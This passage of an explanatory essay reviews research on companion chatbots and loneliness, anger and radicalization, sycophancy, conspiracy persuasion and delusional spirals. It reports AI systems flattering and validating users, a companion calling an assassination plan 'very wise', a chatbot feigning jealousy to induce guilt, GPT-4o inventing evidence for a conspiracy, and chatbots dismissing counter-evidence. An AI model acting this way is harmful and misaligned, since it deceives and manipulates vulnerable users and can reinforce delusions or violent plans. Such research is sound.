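However, holding time constant may hide part of the effect. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text. If an engaging voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them dependent, a comparison that holds time constant will leave out that harm. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but they chose how long to talk, and unhappiness may have led them to talk longer.

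The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, that the trial recruited 2,539 people, so fewer than two in five completed it. The results exclude anyone who quit because the chatbot bored or upset them.

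The two trials seem to disagree about emotional conversation. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics were less dependent (−0.06) but slightly lonelier (0.03) than people who chose their own topics, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' British trial, emotional topics increased reliance. The comparison groups explain some of this, since people who chose their own topics could also talk about their feelings, while people debating policy mostly could not. The measures also differ. Kirk and colleagues counted people as more reliant if they wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions or acted on its advice, and a conversation about tax policy offers little advice to act on.

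In a smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. The trial did not vary the companion's emotional style, so it provides no evidence about gain, but it gives some reason to doubt that companions are unusually addictive for ordinary people.

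### Do chatbots make people lonely?

In all these trials, people talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day because researchers had asked them to. Real use varies far more from person to person. Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs of emotional use such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most of the heavy voice mode users they studied most closely, about 6,000 people, showed each sign rarely or never. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. The average effect could therefore be close to zero even if chatbots seriously harmed or helped a small minority.

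*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion users, surveyed 1,182 people on Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. People who used them more intensively at the end spent less time with others in person (a standardized coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

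Early use had no direct association with later well-being, and its indirect associations were tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03. Zhang and colleagues also measured later chatbot use, time with other people and final well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Chatbot use may have reduced the time people spent with friends, or someone who moved to a new city during the year might have lost touch with friends, become unhappy and then turned to a chatbot. The researchers adjusted for well-being a year earlier, but that does not remove the effect of a move that happened afterwards.

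Loneliness clearly comes before some chatbot use. In the ChatGPT trial, Phang and colleagues found more emotional content in the conversations of people who had been lonelier at the start. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) likewise reports that people who turn to AI for companionship are lonelier than others. We would therefore expect surveys to find lonely people among the users of companion apps, whether or not the apps make anyone lonelier. Use could also lead to fewer evenings with friends, which would create a slow version of the feedback loop, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that loneliness leads to use.

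### The AI amplifier effect

Interviews can't establish cause, but they show how differently people fare. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in intimate, mostly romantic relationships with chatbots. Nearly all the participants were women, and most were recruited through rednote, a Chinese social media platform. The relationships had lasted from one month to almost five years, and ten participants also had a human partner. Unlike the man who went looking for Xia, many knew they were talking to a machine. One said she knew her partner was a server somewhere, but that the butterflies in her stomach were real.

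Some participants described lasting improvements. One woman first modelled her chatbot on a violent ex-partner and gradually reshaped it into a guide. She reported becoming calmer at work, where complaints used to enrage her. Another said her relationship with her human partner improved once the chatbot relieved some of her stress. Several noticed they were using their chatbots too much and made an effort to see people more.

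The same constant, agreeable attention seems to have harmed others. Eight participants said they had become less interested in spending time with friends and family. One woman described herself as more selfish and quick to get upset when friends disagreed with her. Her therapist had first suggested talking to an AI and later advised against relying on it, but by then she found it hard to accept a neutral view and insisted that the chatbot "must be on my side".

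Pang and colleagues call this the AI amplifier effect. In their account, a chatbot intensifies whatever pattern the user brings, so one person becomes more resilient and another more avoidant. This claim is broader than saying that a chatbot amplifies a single feeling, and interviews without a comparison group can't establish either one. The explanation can also fit almost any outcome after the fact, because both improvement and decline can be attributed to something the participant brought with her. A proper test would measure these tendencies before people started using a chatbot and then predict who would benefit.

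Some of the cases don't fit the idea that chatbots merely intensify users' feelings. The woman with the violent ex-partner had been heartbroken and had contemplated suicide, so such a chatbot should have made her worse. The chatbots also introduced emotions that users hadn't brought. When one man mentioned going out with female friends, his chatbot would act jealous, going quiet and saying it hoped he wouldn't forget it, which made him feel guilty.

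It can also be hard to tell which pattern is healthy. A participant proudly told Pang and colleagues that she no longer needed to rely on men or friends, and they report this as empowerment, but she was also one of the eight who had lost interest in seeing people. Attachment may have mixed effects even within one person. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a survey in which users who were more attached to their chatbots reported greater well-being but had a less clear sense of who they were.

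Posts on public forums cover a similar range. For *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help analyse 22,374 discussions from the Character.AI community on Reddit. About a fifth described emotional attachment. One user credited the app with getting them through "a really dark time". Another was failing at school after using it in class, and a third was sobbing because the creator of a favourite character had deleted their account. One cried when a character in a story about infidelity told her "you just weren't enough for me", which suggests that role-play can hurt even when the user has chosen the plot. A few had built chatbots of dead partners or pets. One man said he felt numb but comforted after talking to a copy of his girlfriend, and another user warned him that the copy might replace his memories of her.

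These figures describe what people post, so a fifth of the discussions on a fan forum doesn't mean a fifth of users. Pang and colleagues' sample is also limited to people whose relationships were ongoing, which leaves out anyone who got bored or was hurt enough to quit.

People also use general-purpose chatbots to regulate their emotions. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit posts by people who used them to work through feelings and rehearse difficult conversations. Other forum members sometimes endorsed this and sometimes challenged it. Their responses matter because they bring another person into an exchange that otherwise involves only the user and the chatbot. One of Pang and colleagues' participants, a married woman with an AI partner, made a point of contacting users who seemed too absorbed in theirs.

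### When there is nobody else to talk to

The case for expressive companions is strongest for people with few alternatives. Xu and colleagues point to studies in which companions gave isolated users meaningful support and, in some cases, eased suicidal thoughts in students who had no one else to talk to. They argue that making a chatbot colder does not make it safer, since a lack of recognition can hurt people, particularly those who are used to being disbelieved. They also expect users who can't find warmth in a well-supervised product to look for it in one with fewer safeguards.

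The trials lend this some support. Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. In the ChatGPT trial, people who were already highly dependent early on ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text (−0.13). *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* reports that people seeking companionship get more relief from loneliness when the AI seems human to them, so making it seem less human might reduce that relief.

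Most trial participants were not isolated and had not chosen a companion for themselves, which may matter a great deal. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared human listeners with a chatbot that wrote almost four times as many words per turn. The chatbot's support was better only for people who had chosen it, so trials that assign a chatbot to everyone may underestimate what it does for the people who seek one out. But talking to the chatbot also shifted the preferences of people who had not chosen it, and in the British trial, warm chatbots increased the intention to seek AI companionship. Together, these results suggest that using companions creates some of the demand for them.

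The main worry about companion chatbots is that they displace other people. This matters less for someone with almost no company to lose, such as a housebound man whom nobody visits. But few people are that isolated, and Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations were associated with a further drop in socializing among participants who already socialized little (−0.04). The effect is small, but for someone who sees one neighbour a week, losing that weekly visit would be serious.

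A chatbot can, in principle, be warm and also encourage users to see other people. In the ChatGPT trial, the text version was the most empathetic of the three and suggested social activities most often, in about 15% of its messages. But its users were lonelier and more dependent than the voice users once time was held constant. The difference between typing and talking may explain that, but the result is little evidence that such suggestions do much by themselves. The woman who worries about her friends probably already knows that friendship is important. A chatbot might help her more by acknowledging how miserable her evenings are and then helping her write to a friend.

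## Anger, grievance and extreme views

The woman who worries about her friends wants to keep them, but anger more often pushes people to cut someone off, blame them or get even. People can also be angry at an institution or a whole group, as well as at one person. Suppose a man loses his job when a factory closes. He tells a chatbot that he is furious, that the mayor took a bribe to let the owners leave, and that somebody ought to punish the mayor.

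His message expresses anger, certainty about the bribe and perhaps some readiness to act, and each of these can change without the others. He might wake up calmer but surer of the bribe. He might stay furious for a year and only complain, or he might plan revenge coldly. A chatbot that judged the danger by his tone would get all of these cases wrong.

### Why most angry people are no danger

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, several researchers described the path to terrorism as a series of stages, from grievance through ideology to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, argue that this conflates having extreme opinions with taking extreme action. They represent each as a separate pyramid, with many people at the base and few at the top.

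| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal duty to take up violence | Breaks the law to attack civilians |
| Third | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Second | Believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Campaigns legally |
| Base | Does not care about the cause | Does nothing |

People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high place in one does not imply a high place in the other. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them, based on comparing polls with rough counts of offenders. In the United States and Britain, at least 5% of Muslims told pollsters that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. That is tens of thousands of people, while perhaps hundreds took part in jihadist action.

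Violent thoughts are common outside politics too. McCauley and Moskalenko cite research in which up to 91% of college students reported having had homicidal thoughts. If the furious employee writes "I could kill her", the words alone are very weak evidence that the manager is in danger. A chatbot that treated every such message as a threat would nearly always be wrong and would insult many people who were only angry.

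People can also act without extreme opinions. Some join a violent group out of love for a friend already in it, and others want revenge, status or an escape from their own problems. Means and opportunity matter as well. Humam al-Balawi, who later bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan, wrote furious jihadist posts for months but did not act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan.

Lone attackers are the hardest cases for this model, and perhaps the most relevant to chatbots, which usually talk to people one-on-one. McCauley and Moskalenko think some are isolated and have a grievance and mental health problems, while others have ordinary social lives but feel unusually strong sympathy for victims of injustice. Clayton Waagner, who shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, turned to action while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter. A surge of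 feeling may lead such a person to act on an opinion, so calming them at that moment could matter a great deal.

It may be easier to influence what most people do than what they believe. In *The ABC Model*, McCauley (2020) suggests that efforts to turn people away from radical action might work better without trying to change their opinions. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) recommend promoting non-violent activism and addressing grievances without reinforcing extremist narratives. A chatbot could help the factory worker request the council's records or organize a petition without first persuading him that the mayor is honest. The records might also show whether there was a bribe.

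### Does venting get anger out?

Many people think of anger as pressure that builds until they release it. On this view, a chatbot should encourage the factory worker to vent, and perhaps join in.

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined earlier studies to test the idea that anger is like pressure that vigorous activity can release. It covered 154 studies with 10,189 participants, according to Ohio State University's *Your Student Life* (2024). The review compared activities that raise arousal, such as running, with activities that lower it, such as deep breathing and meditation. On average, arousal-raising activities made almost no difference to anger (a standardized effect of −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.09). Calming activities reduced anger in both students and criminal offenders, whether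 a therapist or a digital platform delivered them.

The effects of arousal-raising activities averaged near zero but varied considerably from study to study. The result for calming activities doesn't mean that a chatbot should tell angry users to breathe, because people in a meditation study have agreed to meditate, while the users who complained about GPT-5.2 Instant had asked for something else.

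Telling someone about one's anger also differs from going for a run. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* describes research in which venting to a chatbot reduced young adults' negative feelings more when their arousal was medium to high. It is not clear why. The chatbot might have helped by acknowledging the feeling or suggesting ways to cope, and those who benefited might have been especially motivated. The finding is compatible with Kjærvik and Bushman's if writing to an attentive listener lowers arousal, as the experiments on validation suggest it might.

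How people deal with an emotion afterwards may matter more than whether they express it. *Emotion Regulation and Aggression* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2025) combined 171 studies of how aggression relates to strategies for managing emotions, such as rumination, suppression and reappraisal. People who relied more on unhelpful strategies tended to be more aggressive (a correlation of 0.33). Helpful strategies were only weakly linked to lower aggression (−0.09), and that link was no longer significant after a correction for publication bias. These correlations don't establish cause, but they suggest that a chatbot might do more good by not encouraging a harmful habit, such as going over an insult every night, than by teaching a helpful one.

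### Approval from a crowd and from a chatbot

When people who already agree discuss an issue, their views tend to become more extreme. Psychologists call this group polarization and usually give two explanations. Each person hears new arguments, nearly all for the side they already favor. People also want the group's respect, so they try to seem at least as committed as everyone else. McCauley and Moskalenko add that a group has more power over members who have nobody else to turn to.

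Approval can also teach people to express more anger. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users whose outraged tweets attracted more likes and shares than usual were more likely to express outrage later. Experiments with 240 people suggested that the feedback caused some of this increase. Users also adapted to the norms of their networks. Those in the most extreme networks, where outrage was common, responded less to feedback on their own posts. But the study measured only the outrage people expressed, and people can learn to sound angrier without feeling angrier.

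Talking to a single chatbot changes several of these conditions. The factory worker can't gain a reputation by impressing it, and it won't compete with him to be the mayor's fiercest critic. He also has less reason to exaggerate in private than in front of a crowd. But nobody else hears the conversation, so nobody can object, and an agreeable chatbot approves every time, while most angry posts get little response. It can also produce arguments for his side for as long as he wants them. A chatbot should therefore be a weak substitute for a crowd if polarization comes mainly from seeking status, but it could be a strong one if polarization comes mainly from hearing one-sided arguments.

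### Agreeable chatbots and political views

The evidence favors the arguments. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their view, others with a version instructed to question it, and others with the default model. A control group talked about cats and dogs. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design.

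The validating version made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than the control group's and 4.04 points more certain, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). The questioning version made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Without special instructions, GPT-4o had no significant effect on extremity. These are small changes after one brief chat, and the study doesn't show whether they would last or accumulate.

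The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation by having chatbots agree or disagree with people, either with or without supplying facts. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeable one ended up more extreme than those who talked to the disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no difference in extremity, but validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Rathje and colleagues also found that people considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so a user who is getting facts from only one side may well think the chatbot is being fair.

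People can become more certain of a belief even when the subject is unlikely to anger them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people guessed at a hidden rule about number sequences while a chatbot gave them examples. An ordinary GPT chatbot raised their confidence by 5.4 points on average, and its effects were indistinguishable from those of a chatbot instructed to give only examples that fitted the participant's guess. Examples drawn at random from the true rule would sometimes have contradicted the guess.

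Yet agreeable chatbots do not always push people further in the direction they already lean. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 1,500 participants on well-known decision problems, such as how much money to share with a stranger or which public policies to support. For each of ten problems randomly selected from a set of 30, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided after talking to an ordinary chatbot, after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or with no chat at all.

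The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than no chat did.

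Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a biased adviser conveys useful information, and that people who expect flattery discount it. Similarly, Chandra and colleagues' simulated users spiralled much less often when they knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic. But someone deciding how to divide money has no grievance to defend. The factory worker may also ask only for proof of the bribe, and then even an accurate chatbot will mostly give him evidence for one side.

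### When a chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel

Personal conflicts are closer to the employee's situation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. The models approved more often than people did on advice questions and descriptions of bad behaviour. They also sided with the writer an average of 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's readers had decided the writer was in the wrong.

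Three experiments then tested the effect of such approval. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined they had written one of these posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own, such as one about excluding someone, with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the differences, on 7-point scales, between people who received approval and those who received disapproval.

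| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated author | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Making amends meant apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. The approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

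A warm, friendly tone made no significant difference to either outcome, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. People became surer of themselves whether the approval sounded affectionate or mechanical, which strongly supports treating endorsement separately from emotional intensity. But training a model to sound warm can change what it says. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that models trained to be warmer cast doubt on the Moon landings. A developer who wanted only a kinder tone could therefore also get a model that endorses users' views more.

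The main weakness of these experiments is the comparison. In the live chat, the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues. The gap of 1.03 points therefore combines the effects of approval and disapproval. Approval may have made people more self-righteous, or it may have had no effect and the criticism humbled them.

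A comparison with a neutral chatbot gave a more reassuring result. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,099 people in which one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain than users of a chatbot that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of a neutral one.

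Neutral replies may not be a clean baseline either. Cheng and colleagues left them out because people often read them as quiet agreement. If so, both neutral and sycophantic chatbots might leave people more convinced than no chat would, and comparing the two would not show this. An experiment on real quarrels with a no-chat group would help settle the question.

The three-week study did find that people with the sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the sycophantic chatbot making users feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. So the employee might become less satisfied with the time she spends with friends, even if she thinks no worse of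 her manager.

Warning people about a chatbot's sycophancy does little to reduce its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a permanent banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot a little less than people who saw no banner, but they were about as sure of being in the right and no more willing to make amends. Flattery may work partly by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change how understood they felt.

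People usually like agreement, but only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. Yet Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings generally rose as replies became neutral or mildly affirming, then fell as replies became flattering. When the conflict was about a personal relationship, however, perceived warmth rose again for the most flattering replies. A hurt or angry person may therefore accept flattery that would put them off in a conversation about work.

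Becoming less willing to make amends is a bad result if the user was at fault, but may not be if someone else was. Cheng and colleagues chose imagined conflicts in which most readers blamed the writer, so an apology was probably due. The employee whose work was taken owes her manager no apology. A chatbot that always recommended reconciliation would fail her, just as a sycophantic one fails someone who has behaved badly.

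### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Opposing facts should be able to reduce the certainty that one-sided facts can build. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against their reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction persisted two months later.

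Such conversations can also work while the events are fresh. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments with 472 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and 1,042 in the days after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in 2025. All participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Talking to a chatbot that argued against these views reduced belief more than discussing an irrelevant topic or reading a fixed fact sheet. Evidence that the conversations affected other conspiracy beliefs one to two months later was mixed.

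The same method can spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards reduced belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 when it argued for it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as effective in both directions.

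One participant began 49% confident that the government used aircraft trails to control behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, that confidence fell to 10%. The corrections also left participants as a group less convinced than they had been at the start. But participants received the corrections immediately and in full, which does not usually happen to people misled at home.

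When told to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments, GPT-4o raised belief in them by 4.6 points, about two thirds less than without the accuracy instruction. The instruction left it about as good at arguing against them. Sometimes it began collecting true facts for a theory and ended up arguing against it. When it kept promoting the theory, it could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, much like Chandra and colleagues' truthful but sycophantic chatbot. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for conspiracy theories and reduced belief in them even when told to promote them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

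Costello and colleagues also found a gap between belief and action. They asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. After a chatbot argued for it, willingness rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may have become more convinced in private but remained cautious about their reputations. The sharing was hypothetical, so the results are only a rough guide to what people would do.

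### Did the conversations work by calming people or by evidence?

Evidence explains how persuasive the models are better than tone does. Instructing GPT-4o to make only accurate claims greatly weakened its case for conspiracy theories, even though the instruction did not ask it to be calmer or less friendly. Costello and colleagues also cite other research that attributes language models' persuasiveness to the large amount of relevant evidence they present. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment supports this explanation, because validation without facts did not make people's attitudes more extreme.

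Rapport doesn't explain the results well. People found the chatbots that argued against their theory less collaborative than the ones that argued for it, but both kinds changed beliefs by similar amounts. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that flattery made people more willing to accept unwelcome information. A respectful tone may still keep someone in the conversation long enough to hear the evidence, but none of these experiments shows that the tone itself persuades people.

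The fixed fact sheet also contained evidence but worked less well. Unlike the fact sheet, a chatbot can address the particular reason someone believes a theory. If the factory worker's suspicion comes from a photograph of the mayor at dinner with the owner, a general article about honest local government would not help. A useful reply would ask when the dinner took place and what the council decided afterwards.

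Evidence may not calm him, however. The experiments on conspiracy beliefs mainly measured what people believed, so they don't show whether anyone became less angry. Even if he learns that there was no bribe, he has still lost his job and may be just as angry with the owners.

### The man with the crossbow

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, a romantic companion he had created on Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". In October 2023, a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

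We can't tell from this case whether the chatbot, Sarai, caused the attack. Chail had a political grievance about the 1919 massacre by British troops in Amritsar, and the judge accepted that he had become psychotic. Before he began talking to Sarai, he had also applied for police and military posts, apparently to get close to the royal family. He might have gone to Windsor in December 2021 without the chatbot, but it might also have removed a last doubt or made him feel that somebody supported him.

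The replies were plainly bad, whatever their effect. They were also quite calm, endorsing a plan to kill someone with the mild phrase "very wise". Chail had stated an intention and named a target, which is far stronger evidence of danger than the employee's "I could kill her". A better reply would have told him clearly that he must not do it, asked whether he had a weapon, as a crisis worker asks a caller about suicide, and urged him to put any weapon out of reach and contact someone who could help that night.

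## Excitement, grand ideas and mania

The replies Chail received were admiring, not angry. Admiration is usually harmless, and people who share good news generally hope for some. There is a fairly strong case for calming rage and panic, but someone who has just got a job doesn't need to feel less happy about it. Excitement is harder to respond to when it comes with a factual claim, such as that the user has found a formula that breaks encryption.

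### The case for joining in

Psychologists use the term capitalization for telling other people about good news and benefiting further from doing so. *What Do You Do When Things Go Right?* (Gable, Reis and colleagues, 2004) reports four studies of it. In the first, 154 students kept a diary for a week and told somebody about the day's best event on 71% of days. On those days their mood was better (by 0.20 points on a 5-point scale) and they were more satisfied with life (by 0.23) than the importance of the event would predict. Their negative feelings were about the same whether or not they told anyone.

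In two more studies, people in 59 dating couples and 89 married couples reported how their partners usually reacted to good news. The table shows how each reaction correlated with the married couples' daily satisfaction ratings over two weeks.

| Partner's usual reaction | Example, paraphrased from the questionnaire | Wives | Husbands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | Asks a lot of questions about it | 0.34 | 0.47 |
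| Quietly supportive | Says little, but is happy for me | −0.34 | −0.23 |
| Deflating | Points out the possible downsides | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Uninterested | Doesn't pay much attention | −0.37 | −0.45 |

The second row is surprising because quiet loyalty tends to go with better relationships when couples quarrel, but it went with worse ones when the partner shared good news. A chatbot trained to be measured with angry users might therefore disappoint happy ones. These are correlations, though, and people in happy marriages may simply notice their partner's enthusiasm more.

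The experiments in *Are You Happy for Me?* (Reis, Smith and colleagues, 2010) come closer to showing cause. In one, 104 students rated several recent events by marking a 17-centimetre line that ran from "pretty good" to "the best thing that ever happened to me". Some then spent eight minutes describing one event to an interviewer trained to be enthusiastic. Others wrote about it privately, watched a comedy or did a word search. After the enthusiastic interview, students' ratings of the event rose by about a centimetre more than their ratings of an event they hadn't discussed. None of the other activities had a significant effect.

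In a second experiment, with 83 students, ratings of the discussed event rose by 0.91 with an enthusiastic interviewer and by 0.36 with one who slouched and yawned. Both results are fragile, because they lost statistical significance when Reis and colleagues put back a handful of outliers they had excluded. A two-week diary study of 214 students was consistent with these results. Enthusiasm also affected how people treated the listener. In a street experiment with 248 students, 68% returned an accidental overpayment of a dollar to an enthusiastic interviewer and 48% to a neutral one.

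None of these studies used a chatbot. Reis and colleagues think enthusiasm works partly by showing that the listener values the person and isn't envious, and a chatbot that responds enthusiastically to everybody's news gives little sign of either. But their interviewers were strangers, so a close relationship is evidently not essential. *Interpersonal capitalization in esports enhances players’ psychological resources and well-being* also cites evidence that sharing good news helps whatever the response, in which case a chatbot's level of excitement may not matter much.

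Some developers' tests already reward AI for amplifying good news. *CompanionBench* gives its top mark to a reply that amplifies the news and matches the user's energy, and its bottom mark to one like "don't get too excited". It also marks down generic praise. "Great job" is a poor reply to someone who has passed an exam on the third attempt, because it ignores the effort it took to pass.

In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, a listener's enthusiasm made people think the event had been better, even after the researchers allowed for the change in mood. This amplification is welcome for a holiday or a first date, since nobody else can tell you that you are wrong about how much it meant. But whether a formula breaks encryption doesn't depend on how its inventor feels about it, and an attentive listener who makes people value an idea more can also make them overvalue it.

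Something similar may happen with bad news. In the diary study, people who received more helpful and comforting responses to the day's worst event later rated that event worse than their original ratings predicted. Reis and colleagues suggest that the comfort may have confirmed how bad the event was.

### How an idea becomes momentous

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes severe cases of this. Moore and colleagues studied the content of chat logs from 19 harmed users, the same logs that Mehta and colleagues later used to model who was influencing whom. Moore's team developed 28 labels and had a language model apply them to 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. In nine of the 19 logs, the user had come to believe in a new pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light.

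More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. Both categories are broad. Sycophancy here includes restating what the user has said, which chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages and which crisis line workers do routinely. Signs of delusion include any claim that the chatbot is conscious, and only 15.5% of users' messages expressed clearly delusional thinking.

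More worryingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. Moore and colleagues often saw the two habits combined. The chatbot would rephrase a remark, extend it, and present the result as unique and important. When one user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". A chatbot told another user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

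Restating an idea this way flatters the user and also gives them a better-worded, more ambitious version of a loose thought, which they may then defend as their own. Evidence against the idea didn't always help. When one user brought articles and the views of people they knew, the chatbot dismissed both. It also persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others were working to suppress.

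Infatuation was common too. When users expressed romantic interest, chatbots were 7.4 times as likely to express it within their next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that they were sentient. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Messages that attributed grand significance also preceded longer conversations. Romantic messages may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to send them.

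The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that these habits separate harmful conversations from ordinary ones.

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who had been through such spirals. The participants often began with practical tasks, such as creative work, and moved on to role-play, emotional support or intense collaboration. Many described building a complicated project or theory with a chatbot that praised it highly, and some came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority. Some then publicized the work, contacted outsiders or tried to patent it. Participants lost sleep, money and relationships. The interviews show how reasonable the first steps can look, but they do not independently confirm the chat logs, because many of the same people took part in both studies.

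### Allan Brooks and the formula

Allan Brooks, a father of three from Toronto, had used ChatGPT for recipes and financial advice, according to Futurism. He had no history of mental illness, but over 21 days and about 300 hours of conversation in May 2025, he came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical framework with extraordinary powers.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. Adler (2025), *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, and press accounts all show ChatGPT repeatedly raising its estimate of what Brooks has found without any new evidence. The table pairs some of these moments with suggested replies, in the last column, that would have been more factual.

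| Situation | What ChatGPT did | A more factual reply |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks explored a mathematical idea | Treated it as a major discovery | "I like this question. What does your version predict that ordinary maths doesn't?" |
| The idea seemed to threaten internet security | Urged him to warn the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency | "Let's see if it can break a small test key. Until it does, there's nothing to report." |
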